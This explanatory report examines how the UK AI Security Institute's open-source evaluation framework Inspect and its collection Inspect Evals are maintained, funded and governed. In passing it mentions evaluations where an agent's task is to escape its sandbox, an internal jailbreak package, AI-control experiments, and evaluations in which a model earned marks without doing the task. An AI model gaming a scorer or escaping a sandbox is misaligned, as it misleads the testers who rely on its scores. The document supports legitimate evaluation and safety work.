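# Who maintains, funds and governs government-built open-source tools for testing AI

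## What an evaluation tool does and what it takes to keep one working

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can solve competition mathematics problems or break into a computer, or whether it refuses harmful requests. An evaluation framework is software that gives the test to the model, records what the model does and scores the results. Several governments have written software of this kind and published the code for anyone to use. Britain's framework is Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024. Other governments, researchers and AI companies now use it or contribute to it, so they have a stake in who maintains it.

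AI companies were already testing their own models when the British government began testing them, and the government saw that as the problem. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. His argument supports testing by government, but it does not explain why a government should write the test software, since officials could have used someone else's.

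JJ Allaire, who created Inspect while on AISI's staff, wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each kept their own versions of the same tests, which duplicated work and left the tests with little outside review. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) presented Inspect as a way towards a consistent approach across countries. AISI also saw technical problems with the environments then available for testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over several steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that some of these environments ran Python code securely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files.

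### One test from start to finish

In these tools, an evaluation is one test written for a framework. It consists of a set of problems, instructions for running them and a scoring rule. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* guide has a short example with only one problem. The question is whether the current directory contains a file named "bar.txt", and the stored answer is "Yes". The problem entry also includes the file, which contains the word "hello" and which Inspect puts in place before the test begins.

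The tester picks a model by typing its name. Inspect then sends the question through its provider code, the part of a framework that sends requests to one company's models and reads the replies. Companies format requests differently, so a framework needs provider code for each one. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* introduction, testers must install an extra package to use OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Google's or Mistral's models and supply an access key from the company. A government that owns its framework therefore still needs a company's key to test that company's models, unless it can run them on its own machines.

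The model receives the question and a description of a tool it may use, here a function that lists the files in a directory. The model cannot run the function itself, so it replies with a request to use it. Inspect runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and returns the list of files. The model then writes its answer. In this test the sandbox is a container that the program Docker creates on the tester's machine.

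Many evaluations let an agent run any command, not just harmless ones such as listing files. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI is mainly worried about agents damaging infrastructure by accident, according to its toolkit announcement, though it also runs evaluations in which the agent's task is to escape. Inspect's automatic Docker settings cut the container off from the network. Custom settings replace these entirely, so the container has internet access unless the tester blocks it.

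The next part of an evaluation is the scorer, which turns a model's output into a mark. The scorer here checks only whether the answer contains the word "Yes", so a model that guessed "Yes" without looking at any files would pass. Some answers can't be marked by matching text. For example, 2x+3 and 3+2x are equal but written differently, so an example in the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* uses a model to decide whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. That example uses the model being tested as the judge, although a tester can substitute another. Small choices like these affect marks, which is one reason it matters who approves the code.

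Inspect finishes by writing a log. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide, the log contains the names of the task and the model, each question with the model's output, the target answer and the score, and any errors. It also contains the raw requests and replies for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails. A reader who suspects that the model made a lucky guess can check the log to see whether the model ever listed the files.

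Few testers write everything from scratch. An evaluation collection is a library of ready-made evaluations that run on a framework. Inspect's companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The framework and the collection are separate codebases with separate teams.

### Why the software decays

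A framework connects companies' models, programming libraries and datasets on public websites, all of which other people control. When one of these changes, code that nobody has touched can stop working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026), the public list of changes to Inspect, includes several cases from October 2026 alone.

The interface to a model can change. When Perplexity, an AI search company, moved its Sonar models to a new interface, Inspect's requests to them failed until a release on 21 October fixed the problem. New models also need support, which Inspect added for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 14 October and for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra two weeks later. An update to a library, a package of ready-made code that a program depends on, can conflict with the program. Inspect's provider code for Anthropic's models relies on a library called "anthropic" and failed with version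 2.0 of that library.

The datasets that evaluations rely on can move or disappear. MATH is a set of 12,500 competition problems long used to test mathematical reasoning. According to Inspect Evals' *MATH* page, the original disappeared from the hosting site Hugging Face on 16 January 2025, after The Art of Problem Solving sent a copyright notice. The maintainers switched the evaluation to another copy. In May 2026 they were still correcting how the evaluation's scorer reads mathematical notation.

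Evaluation tools can also have security faults, which the agent being tested may exploit. Until a release on 15 October 2026, an Inspect function for reading files from a Docker sandbox unpacked agent-controlled archives on the host, the machine outside the sandbox, and could fill its disk. Fixes to Inspect address only part of the risk. Under AISI's sandboxing guide, users are responsible for security updates to Docker and the operating system beneath it.

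Research on similar software suggests that this burden is normal. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined the public records of tools that test how well models withstand attack. Much of the upkeep was keeping pace with other people's software, and issues involving programming interfaces took longest to resolve, at 54.41 days on average. Those tools are not government frameworks, and a few very slow cases can pull up an average, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Evaluations need repair too, as well as the frameworks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls the backlog of faulty tasks in a test "benchmark maintenance debt". It describes repairing Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, and re-running 19 agents on it. The agents' reported accuracy changed, but their ranking largely held.

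Checking a repair can take more effort than writing it. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe the checking routine at Inspect Evals, where they were maintainers. Automated tests confirm that the code runs. People then read the logs to make sure a model, or a human, could complete the problems, because a broken tool can make a model look incapable. They also run leading models on part of the evaluation and expect a result within 5% of the published one. Mismatches are fairly common, since the original researchers often don't report settings that affect the score. Model calls cost money, so contributors often test a random sample, capped at $100 or at 10 to 20% of the problems, and accept that they may miss rare faults. The manual checks start again when someone updates the evaluation.

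### How a repair reaches users

A programmer who has written a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. Anyone whose code is accepted is a contributor, paid or unpaid. Accepted changes reach users in a release, a numbered version of the software that the maintainers publish.

Some releases contain a breaking change, which may make code that worked with the previous release fail or behave differently. Inspect's release of 15 October 2026 stopped supporting versions of the Python programming language older than 3.11, so a laboratory using an older version had to upgrade Python or stay on an earlier release of Inspect. A repair can also be a breaking change, and AISI listed the Perplexity repair as one.

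Users pin the software, meaning they fix the exact version they use, so that later releases cannot alter a result. They can pin the sandbox too. Inspect's default Docker container starts from a published template whose contents can change while its name stays the same, and AISI's guide shows users how to pin one exact copy. However, a pinned version receives no security fixes, and pinning does not prevent changes to the outside services the software connects to. A laboratory that had pinned an old version of Inspect would still have lost access to Perplexity's models when the company moved them.

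### What an open-source licence provides

An open-source licence is the legal text through which a copyright holder lets anyone use the code. Inspect carries the MIT licence, which is reproduced in full on the Open Source Initiative's page *The MIT License*. Anyone with a copy may use, change, publish, distribute and sell the software without paying a fee, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the permission text. An AI company may therefore run Inspect in private, or modify it and sell the result, without telling AISI.

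The licence also protects users by allowing a fork, a separate copy that others develop without the original owner. If AISI closed, or took Inspect in a direction users could not accept, they could carry on from the last published version. They would have to do the work themselves and keep up with each later change of interface. The owner would keep the original repository (the online store that holds the code and its history), and the MIT licence does not transfer the project's name.

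In *Case study*, Allaire (2024) gives trust as a main reason for choosing open source, since independent researchers can review the methods. The licence makes such a review possible, but it doesn't provide reviewers, or money or labour for repairs. The software comes "as is", without warranty, and the authors accept no liability for damage. If a ministry acted on a wrong score, the licence would not oblige anyone to fix the scorer. That duty would have to come from somewhere else, such as an employment contract, a grant agreement or a public body's remit.

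### Who owns, who maintains, who pays and who decides

Running an open-source tool involves four separate roles. The owner holds the repository and the name, even if others write the code. The maintainer reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes releases. Someone pays for that work, and someone decides which changes and evaluations the project accepts. Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. According to Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*, maintainers in some projects are the only people who can change the code directly, while in others they are simply the people listed as maintainers in an introductory file.

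Suppose the digital ministry of a small country publishes and owns a framework called Plumb. Three engineers at a university maintain it, and a charitable foundation pays their salaries through a two-year grant. A committee of five, two of them from AI companies, votes on what it includes.

Suppose the grant runs out. The ministry still owns Plumb, the licence still lets everyone use it and the committee can still meet, but nobody repairs the provider code the next time a company changes its interface. Now suppose the grant continues, and an AI company submits a pull request that changes how Plumb reads replies from the company's own models. The engineers can check that the code works, but the committee decides whether it gives those models an unfair advantage, and AI companies hold two of the committee's five votes. The ministry could overrule the committee if it employs someone who can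 judge the change. The foundation has no vote, but it may still influence the engineers because they know it will decide on the next grant.

Real arrangements can be nearly as divided. AISI jointly created Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. The maintainers who wrote about it worked for Arcadia Impact. Abbas and colleagues report that AISI paid for development and maintenance, while the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported volunteer coordination.

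Open Source Guides, which gives general advice on open source, recommends judging contributions from companies like any others, on their technical merits. This works well when the contributor mainly wants the software to run. But a company that contributes to a test of its own models may also want them to score well, and a purely technical review may not detect that motive.

Users who replace their own software with someone else's lose some control. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how Apollo Research, which tests AI agents, weighed this trade-off. Apollo expected to save effort and share evaluations more easily, but also to have less say over the design, wait longer for new features and depend on maintainers who might have other priorities. It switched after a three-month trial, during which Inspect's developers often added a feature by the morning after Apollo had asked for it. Apollo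 also expected them to maintain the software "for at least a few years" because it had confidence in the team, though the licence does not oblige them to do so.

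## Inspect: who owns, writes and pays for Britain's evaluation framework

The team has changed since it won Apollo's confidence. JJ Allaire, who led it at AISI, has founded Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that maintains several add-ons to Inspect. The British government still holds the main codebase. To judge whether repairs will continue, users therefore have to look at both organisations and at the few programmers who have done much of the work.

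### How AISI built Inspect and released it

Inspect's repository dates from 14 November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Sources differ on when the public could first use the software. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024), a news item on a European Commission website, gives April 2024, while the UK government announced the release on 10 May. The version history in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), a download page for Inspect, begins with two early versions on 3 April 2024, and AISI published six more before the announcement.

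Michelle Donelan, then the science and technology secretary, said she had approved Inspect's open-source release and that this cemented Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wanted other safety institutes, research organisations and academics to build on Inspect and help improve it. Allaire wrote in his 2024 case study that openness also lets AISI influence the standards other organisations follow. These aims give Britain some reason to keep paying for software that foreigners use for free, but a later government could value them differently.

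Before joining AISI, Allaire founded RStudio (now Posit), a company that makes open-source programming tools for data analysis. His position at AISI seems to have been temporary from the start, because Husain (2025) wrote in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* that Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical there.

Programmers can extend Inspect with separate packages and publish them without AISI's approval. AISI also uses separate packages to keep some of its more sensitive methods private while publishing the framework itself. Husain's notes on a talk by Allaire mention an internal AISI package called sheppard, which contains jailbreaks, or techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training. AISI's testers can add a jailbreak from the package to an ordinary Inspect evaluation.

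In 2025 AISI added a sandboxing toolkit for tests that need more than a Docker container on one machine. The toolkit's add-ons let Inspect run agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, or inside virtual machines, which imitate whole computers.

The UK AI Security Institute followed this in June 2026 with an engineering playbook, a guide to everything a testing organisation needs around the framework. AISI divides the work into five layers:

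- Evaluate is the framework itself.
- Isolate covers the sandboxes.
- Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can audit the calls and control their cost.
- Run gives each researcher a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale is for hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, on supercomputers.

AISI suggests that other organisations could use the layers as a plan for "building their own AISI". But the playbook links to open-source code only "where it exists", so a government that followed it would still have to write or buy some of the software. AISI calls the playbook a snapshot and intends to update it.

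### What the government holds and what Meridian holds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps Inspect's code on the code-hosting site GitHub, under the account UKGovernmentBEIS. BEIS was the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government broke up in February 2023, before Inspect existed. A catalogue of public-sector code lists Inspect under AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AISI asks researchers who use Inspect to cite the institute as its author and doesn't name any individual.

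When Anthropic handed Petri, its own testing tool, to Meridian in May 2026, it wrote that Petri was joining "other tools like Inspect and Scout" there, suggesting that Meridian owned all three. But the version of Inspect released on 26 September 2026 still lists UK AISI as the author, and its instructions still direct programmers to the government repository. Anthropic's wording makes more sense as a description of who works on Inspect. Allaire created it, and Meridian, a nonprofit he founded, could well be doing much of the development without owning the result.

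The division is clearer for the add-ons. UK AISI's extensions page lists 20, each with a person or organisation named beside it. Meridian is named beside seven and AISI beside six.

| Maintainer | Sandboxes | Reading and charting results | Writing and running tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Kubernetes, EC2, Proxmox | None | Inspect Cyber, Control Arena, Inspect Evals |
| Meridian Labs | Modal | Inspect Scout, Inspect Viz | Inspect SWE, Inspect Flow, Inspect VS Code, Inspect Harbor |
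| Others | Inspect Policy Sandbox (Arnab Mitra) | Docent (Transluce), Lunette (Fulcrum Research), Inspect WandB (Arcadia) | Petri (Anthropic), Evaljobs (Hugging Face), OpenBench (Groq) |

Two entries are out of date. Anthropic has given up Petri, and a London nonprofit now maintains Inspect Evals, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*.

AISI's add-ons are closely related to its government work. Three isolate agents, Inspect Cyber is for writing tests of hacking ability, and Control Arena is for experiments on monitoring and restraining AI systems. Meridian's add-ons mostly help people run tests and understand the results. Scout, for example, analyses the transcripts of test runs, and Viz draws interactive charts. Inspect SWE connects commercial coding agents such as Claude Code to the framework. Even a beginner is likely to use software from both organisations, because AISI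 "highly" recommends a VS Code extension that Meridian maintains.

The two organisations' code is also closely connected. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* (2025) requires Inspect version 0.3.218 or later. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fixed at least two faults that affected how Inspect works with Scout. Later that month it changed how Inspect reads and writes files in a sandbox, and told the makers of sandbox add-ons to update their code. AISI is responsible for updating the Kubernetes add-on, and Meridian for updating the one for Modal, a commercial cloud service. A staff shortage at either organisation would soon affect the other's users.

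Allaire was an AISI engineer in 2024 and had founded Meridian by June 2026. The first version of Scout came out on 7 September 2025, which suggests that Meridian was active by then, although it could have taken over the project later.

Anthropic describes Meridian as an AI evaluation nonprofit and says moving Petri there will help keep the tool independent of any AI company. But its announcement doesn't identify Meridian's funders or explain who appoints its board. A nonprofit can depend heavily on a single donor, and if most of Meridian's money came from AI companies, its engineers would be writing software to test their funders' models.

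A contract with AISI could oblige Meridian to fix urgent faults within a set time and to train a replacement if a programmer left. Without one, Meridian's staff would be contributing to Inspect voluntarily, like any other outsiders, and could turn to other projects. AISI's announcement of the playbook quotes Allaire as Meridian's founder but mentions no agreement between AISI and Meridian.

### How few people write the code

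Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a snapshot of the project from late August 2025, lists 1,613 pull requests from 155 accounts. Allaire opened 655 of these, from one personal account and one AISI account. A second programmer, who goes by dragonstyle, opened 345. Together they opened 62% of the total. The next busiest account opened 75, and the 140 least active opened about two each.

Pull request counts are an imperfect measure of work, because one request may correct a spelling mistake while another adds a major feature, and the maintainers had accepted only about three-quarters of them. Still, differences in the size of the requests can't easily explain a gap this large on their own.

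Far more users reported faults or requested features than wrote fixes. In the same snapshot, 192 accounts had opened 496 issues, the public notes used for these reports and requests. Allaire's two accounts had opened only 9% of the issues.

A small team can work quickly. On average, a pull request was open for about a day before someone accepted or rejected it, which fits Apollo's experience of getting new features overnight. The speed may have reduced public discussion, since there was only about one comment for every three pull requests. The maintainers may have discussed the changes more in person or in private messages, which that count doesn't include.

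The project had few written rules at the time. Ecosyste.ms, which checks repositories for standard documents, found a licence, a list of changes and a citation file for Inspect, but no governance document, instructions for contributors, security policy or list of the people responsible for each part of the code. Outsiders had to rely on the maintainers' judgement and goodwill. In his 2025 talk, Allaire promised that if someone put effort into a pull request, the team would work with them to get it accepted. He also said that although Inspect contains many tools for agents, such as a web browser, he didn't want to encourage people to use them for anything except evaluations. Husain reports that Allaire relented a little over the browser.

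Publishing a new version requires separate permission. Ecosyste.ms listed two people with that permission on PyPI, the public store from which most users install Python software, and the security company Socket also counts two. Limiting access makes sense because someone who stole one of these accounts could send malicious code to every laboratory that updated. If both people were unavailable, an urgent repair might have to wait, although other staff may be able to release a version by starting the repository's automatic publishing job.

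More people have contributed since then. Allaire spoke of over 100 outside contributors in mid-2025, and by June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute counted more than 240 contributors in total. The number of forks, or copies of the repository on GitHub, also grew from 286 in August 2025 to 550 in June 2026, according to Good First Issue, a site that helps programmers find projects to work on. Few of these forks are likely to be independent versions of Inspect, because programmers often make one just to prepare a pull request.

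None of these figures shows whether the work has become less concentrated. Someone who fixed one typo counts as a contributor, just as Allaire does. Activity has certainly risen. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and Inspect's rose from about 2,100 in August 2025 to more than 6,200 by the end of October 2026. Inspect gained about twice as many in those 14 months as in its first 21. If newcomers wrote a large part of these, the 62% share would have fallen, but the two leading authors could also have become more productive, especially with the help of coding agents.

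### Where the money and labour come from

The British government has paid for part of Inspect through its own staff. Besides Allaire's AISI account, several of the busiest accounts in the 2025 snapshot have "dsit", "aisi" or "BEIS" in their names. The cost of this work is hard to estimate because an engineer may divide a day between the framework and AISI's own tests, so AISI's total budget would be a poor guide to what it spends on Inspect. AISI did not give a budget for the framework in its playbook announcement or say how long it would support it.

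Some of the work on Inspect has been unpaid or funded by donations. Anthony Duong, a programmer who had maintained other open-source tools for AI safety, asked for donations on the funding website Manifund so that he could work on Inspect full-time. He estimated that he was giving up an industry salary of about $15,000 a month. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and then another $10,000 after a good first month. Duong had planned to work for two months but stayed for seven, the last five of them unpaid.

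In that time the maintainers of Inspect and related projects accepted 56 of his pull requests, including 28 to Inspect and 25 to Inspect Evals. He added support for a Google model that operates a computer, a way to edit scores after a test, and automatic replacement of expired access keys. Meridian also based two of its add-ons, Inspect Harbor and the Modal sandbox, on his code. Seven months of his work would have cost about $105,000 at his industry rate. When he last reported, he was asking for another $10,000 and looking for long-term funding.

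Hobbhahn's donations also show how a user can pay for improvements without owning the software. Apollo had just given up its own framework, so it stood to gain from almost anything Duong fixed. But maintenance is insecure when it depends on one donor's decision each month, and new features still need work after the people who wrote them have left. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published repairs to score editing and the replacement of expired keys, areas that Duong had worked on for little or no pay.

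Other users contribute their employees' time. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI agents, says it contributes to Inspect. Apollo Research planned to improve how users configure tests and to add more type safety, which means declaring what kind of data each piece of code accepts so that mistakes show up early. Apollo had prioritised type safety in its own framework and disagreed with Inspect's maintainers about it. Contributing was a way to get some of the changes it wanted, though the maintainers still decided what to accept.

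### What the users would have to replace

AISI probably depends on Inspect more than anyone else. In mid-2025 it used the framework for nearly all its automated evaluations, according to Husain. This is the best reason for outsiders to expect continued support, since the institute would disrupt its own testing if it stopped maintaining the software. The reason is weaker for features that AISI doesn't need. For example, a small organisation might depend on the code for a model that AISI never tests, and AISI would have little reason of its own to repair it.

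If AISI and Meridian both stopped work on Inspect, existing copies would keep running at first, then fail one part at a time as AI companies changed their interfaces. How seriously this affected each user would depend on what they had built.

Apollo would have to find or build a new framework. It had run tens of thousands of test items on its old one, but that software was lightweight and Apollo stopped developing it. Apollo would need new provider code. It would also need secure sandboxes for agents, which it had counted among the features that would take months to build. It would have to rewrite its tests, too. Apollo expected moving its existing tests to Inspect might take weeks, and it has since built its new ones on Inspect. It would also lose an easy way to exchange tests with partners.

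METR has built an open-source platform, based on Inspect, for running evaluations in the cloud. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of its technical staff, described Inspect as "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations. If Inspect were no longer maintained, METR could keep its platform but would have to take over maintaining Inspect or adapt the platform to another framework. Its staff already contribute to Inspect's code, so they would be better placed to maintain a fork than people who had only used the software.

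AISI says other government institutions have adopted both Inspect and the sandboxing toolkit. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is among Inspect's users. A government that began its testing with Inspect may never have written its own framework, so it might have no earlier software to return to if it stopped using Inspect. It would also have to replace the sandboxes, which is risky to do in a hurry.

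AI companies have more engineers than any of these organisations. Husain lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI's Grok among Inspect's adopters. Such companies could repair private copies, so their tests would keep working while those of smaller users failed. The companies would then have the best working tools for testing their own models, and governments would be back in the position Inspect was meant to get them out of.

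Testers can use Inspect's agent bridge to connect agents written with other software. The bridge intercepts an agent's requests to a model, passes them to whichever model is under test and records the exchange. If Inspect disappeared, these agents would not need rewriting, but testers would still have to convert the problems, scorers and logs they had prepared in Inspect's own format.

It is more likely that only one of the two organisations would withdraw. If AISI did, Meridian would be the obvious choice to lead a fork, since its founder wrote so much of the original. Meridian would then need money for the work government staff had been doing, including the Kubernetes sandbox. If Meridian closed, AISI would still hold the repository but might struggle to find people who knew the code. Leaving out Allaire, accounts with names identifying them as government ones had opened only 137 of the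 1,613 pull requests in the 2025 snapshot, or about 8%. The real government share may have been higher, because staff can use personal accounts, as Allaire often did.

A fork would also need a new package name, unless the people who control "inspect-ai" on PyPI handed that name over. Installing Scout also installs the package named "inspect-ai", so Meridian would have to change Scout to install the fork instead. The makers of other add-ons would have to do the same, or their users would keep installing the abandoned version.

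## Inspect Evals: a collection of tests kept up on short contracts

AISI relies on outside labour even more for Inspect Evals than for the framework. In January 2025 it began paying Arcadia Impact to maintain the collection. By September the contract covered less than two-thirds of the engineering time that Arcadia said it needed just to answer contributors and fix faults promptly. Another London nonprofit, Generality Labs, has since taken over the maintenance. The project now accepts code only from people the maintainers have approved.

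### From a set of examples to a shared library

Inspect Evals launched in May 2024 as a set of examples for the new framework, according to the maintainers' *About the Register*. AISI, Arcadia and the Vector Institute then developed it together and officially launched it in November. Allaire announced dozens of evaluations, including most of those that AI companies commonly report for their own models. More than a dozen people had already contributed, and Allaire asked for more.

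The collection grew quickly. Abbas and colleagues counted over 70 evaluations in mid-2025, Arcadia over 90 that September, and the maintainers over 120 in May 2026. UK AISI gave a figure of more than 200 in June 2026, but it was probably counting tasks. One evaluation can contain several tasks that a tester runs separately, and the maintainers also counted over 200 tasks.

Arcadia managed the work through its AI Safety Engineering Taskforce, which Justin Olive and Alexa Abbas had set up. Most of the engineers worked part-time and far from London. The main senior engineer lived in Melbourne and had started as a volunteer in July 2024. Another engineer was studying for a degree in Sydney, and a third worked at an Australian bank. A fourth, who worked on the project four to eight hours a week, also did contract work for Anthropic, whose models the collection tests.

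Arcadia had other links to AISI. In *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, Draganov and Robertson describe an eight-person Arcadia group that works closely with AISI's alignment researchers.

### What it took to accept a volunteer's test

Arcadia found some of its contributors by organising groups of volunteers, with money from Open Philanthropy. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week cohorts in which one technical project manager oversaw five to ten engineers. Each volunteer converted a published test to run on Inspect. After an introductory week, the volunteer wrote a plan that covered how the evaluation would score answers and how to check that it worked. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan, and later the draft code. Volunteers also paired up to try each other's evaluations on part of the data. Each volunteer then submitted a final pull request with a report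 of the results.

The maintainers also chose which tests they wanted from their own list of candidates. They estimated how hard each would be to convert and favoured subjects that the collection covered poorly. They preferred tests that other researchers had cited and that the best models still found difficult. This kept out many tests that nobody except their authors had examined.

Volunteers wrote code for free, but each contribution took up the time of a manager and at least one reviewer, and each accepted evaluation added to the permanent upkeep.

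Checking an evaluation also involves statistics, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many times to repeat a test, the maintainers run a model ten times on 100 randomly chosen questions. They then apply a rule from Evan Miller of Anthropic, which is to pick a number of repeats, K, large enough that:

E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here E[σᵢ²] is the average variance between runs on the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the questions' average scores. Suppose the values are 0.06 and 0.12. With one run, the left side is half as large as the right. With six runs, which cost six times as much as one, it falls to 0.01, and further runs add little.

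A better method of comparing models can save some of that money. Suppose model A gets 70 of 100 questions right and model B gets 60. If a tester treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points, so B might be just as good as A.

Suppose that, in the logs, both models got 58 of the questions right, A alone got 12 and B alone got 2. The tester can now calculate the standard error from the difference between the models on each question, dividing the standard deviation of those differences by the square root of the number of questions. The standard error falls to about 3.6 points and the interval narrows to between 3 and 17, so A's lead is unlikely to be luck. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method and criticise leaderboards that rank models by average scores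 alone. The method requires the results for each question but no extra model calls.

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the maintainers' own 5% check against published results, which often covers only a sample of the questions. If a model's true score is 70%, its score on 100 random questions has a standard error of 4.6 points. A correct evaluation would then differ from the published result by more than five points about a quarter of the time, and a faulty one could easily fall within five points. A larger sample would make the check more reliable but cost more.

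### The shortfall of September 2025

By September 2025 Arcadia Impact had delivered about £110,000 of work on the collection, according to its appeal on Manifund. It could not give an exact figure because its first contract with AISI also covered related work. Arcadia had also often paid contractors from its own budget, including analysts who built a model for estimating costs.

Arcadia had asked AISI to pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff instead of 1.5. It got funding for 1.2, and AISI advised it to look for money elsewhere. Between September and November, it expected to receive £53,000 from the AISI team that had funded the project from the start. Arcadia blamed AISI's tight budget and a new requirement for the contract price to include 20% value added tax (VAT). Arcadia therefore had to pass £20 of every £120 it received to the tax authority, leaving a sixth less for engineers.

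Arcadia expected to have too little engineering time to meet its response targets reliably. Users and contributors had complained about slow replies, so it aimed to answer new pull requests within three days and follow-ups within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. Based on past records, it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. These are probably weekly figures, since 1.2 people working 37.5 hours a week supply 45 hours.

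The 68 hours did not allow for growing demand or urgent requests from prominent users, who sometimes needed an answer within about a day. The allotment also left no time to improve evaluations before someone complained. Arcadia expected pull requests and unrepaired bugs to pile up.

Arcadia asked for $50,000, which would bring its budget for the three months to £90,000 and pay for about 3.0 staff. The staffing figures are hard to reconcile, because at that rate of £30,000 per person, the £53,000 from AISI should have paid for nearly 1.8 people, not 1.2. The lower number may count only engineers, since adding the project manager's 20 or so hours a week to the engineers' 45 gives about 1.7 people. If so, the change from 1.2 to 3.0 overstates the increase. Arcadia said its public appeal left out some details of the budget changes.

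Arcadia said that without the donations it would have to cut either its engineers' hours, which would halt most reviews and repairs, or the managers who coordinated the work. It raised the full $50,000 from individual grantmakers whose budgets come from Manifund. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had also supported Duong's work on Inspect, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder should support the team with "hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars". Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who said evaluations were not his field, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

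The donations made up about 40% of Arcadia's budget for those months. Staff at AISI and CAISI were using the collection, so two governments benefited from maintenance that a few private grantmakers supported.

### What government testers complained about

That September, Arcadia asked users for feedback and received detailed responses from six AISI staff and two CAISI staff. Some did not trust the evaluations and ran their own checks before using them. Allaire had hoped the collection would end this kind of duplicated work.

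Some evaluations crashed, and others failed without warning, for example because a tool was misconfigured or a model had found a way to earn marks without doing the task. These silent failures are worse for a government than crashes. A tester who sees a crash knows there is no result, but a broken tool can make a dangerous model look harmless, and officials may act on the score.

Users also wanted to change scorers and sandboxes without editing an evaluation's source code, and to run hundreds of copies at once without constant errors. Updates to outside libraries had broken some evaluations. Arcadia traced many of the problems to the original research code, which was not written for high-stakes uses such as testing a model before release.

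Arcadia was asking for money, so it had reason to stress the problems, and eight people are a small sample. But the appeal also includes praise from AISI staff. Joe Skinner, who works on cyber and autonomous systems, called the collection core to his research, and Sid Black said the maintainers were always responsive. Duong said they reviewed five of his six pull requests within three working days, just above Arcadia's 80% target. The complaints seem to have been more about how much a small team could check than about the maintainers' attitude.

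To help with the technical problems, Arcadia hired Jay Bailey, who had spent 20 months as a research engineer at AISI. He was due to start in mid-October, halfway through the three-month contract.

### How the project closed its doors to outside code

The maintainers have since restricted contributions in two steps.

| Date | New evaluations | Repairs to existing evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| From November 2024 | Anyone could submit code for the maintainers to review | Anyone could submit code |
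| From 8 May 2026 | Authors keep the code in their own repositories and apply for a listing in a register | Anyone could submit code |
| By 25 September 2026 | As before | Only pre-approved contributors can submit code, and others report faults |

The maintainers explained the May change in *About the Register*. They found they could not sustain quality and compatibility as the number of evaluations in a single package grew. Reproducible results require fixed library versions, but if one evaluation needs version 3 of a library and another needs version 4, a user cannot simply install both together. Users also wanted reliable evaluations, which required thorough checks, but those checks put contributors off and added work with every submission.

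Other open-source projects had faced the same problem. Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, once kept its community's packages in one repository. When that repository became too large, Helm moved them to separate repositories and gave users a central index for finding them. Inspect Evals copied that arrangement.

Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, revised after the May change, still welcomed repairs from outsiders. By 25 September, Generality Labs was maintaining the collection and the project accepted pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), a download page from 23 November, includes a notice with the same restriction. Anyone without approval who finds a fault must report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. The maintainers then assess its severity and cause. The notice does not include a reason for the restriction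 or describe how to gain approval.

AI-written submissions may have contributed to the May change, but the maintainers did not mention them when explaining it. The contribution guide encourages people to use coding agents, provided that a human reviews and tests the code before submitting it. An agent's pull request must start as a draft, and contributors must write their own replies to human reviewers. The maintainers use agents too. Inspect Evals has instructions for agents on how to find the cause of a failed test, then write and submit a fix, or how to search every evaluation for a particular kind of fault.

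Coding agents have made pull requests easy to write, but maintainers still have to check whether they are correct. The later restriction could therefore be a response to too many AI-written requests. It could also reflect a shortage of reviewers or a fear of malicious code. Asking for logs would help in any of these cases, because maintainers could use them to check whether a fault is real before anyone spends time on a repair.

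### Cheaper review and weaker control

To list an evaluation, its author submits a short file with a description and the address of the code. According to Inspect Evals, the listing must point to one exact version of the code, so the author cannot change what users download without submitting an update.

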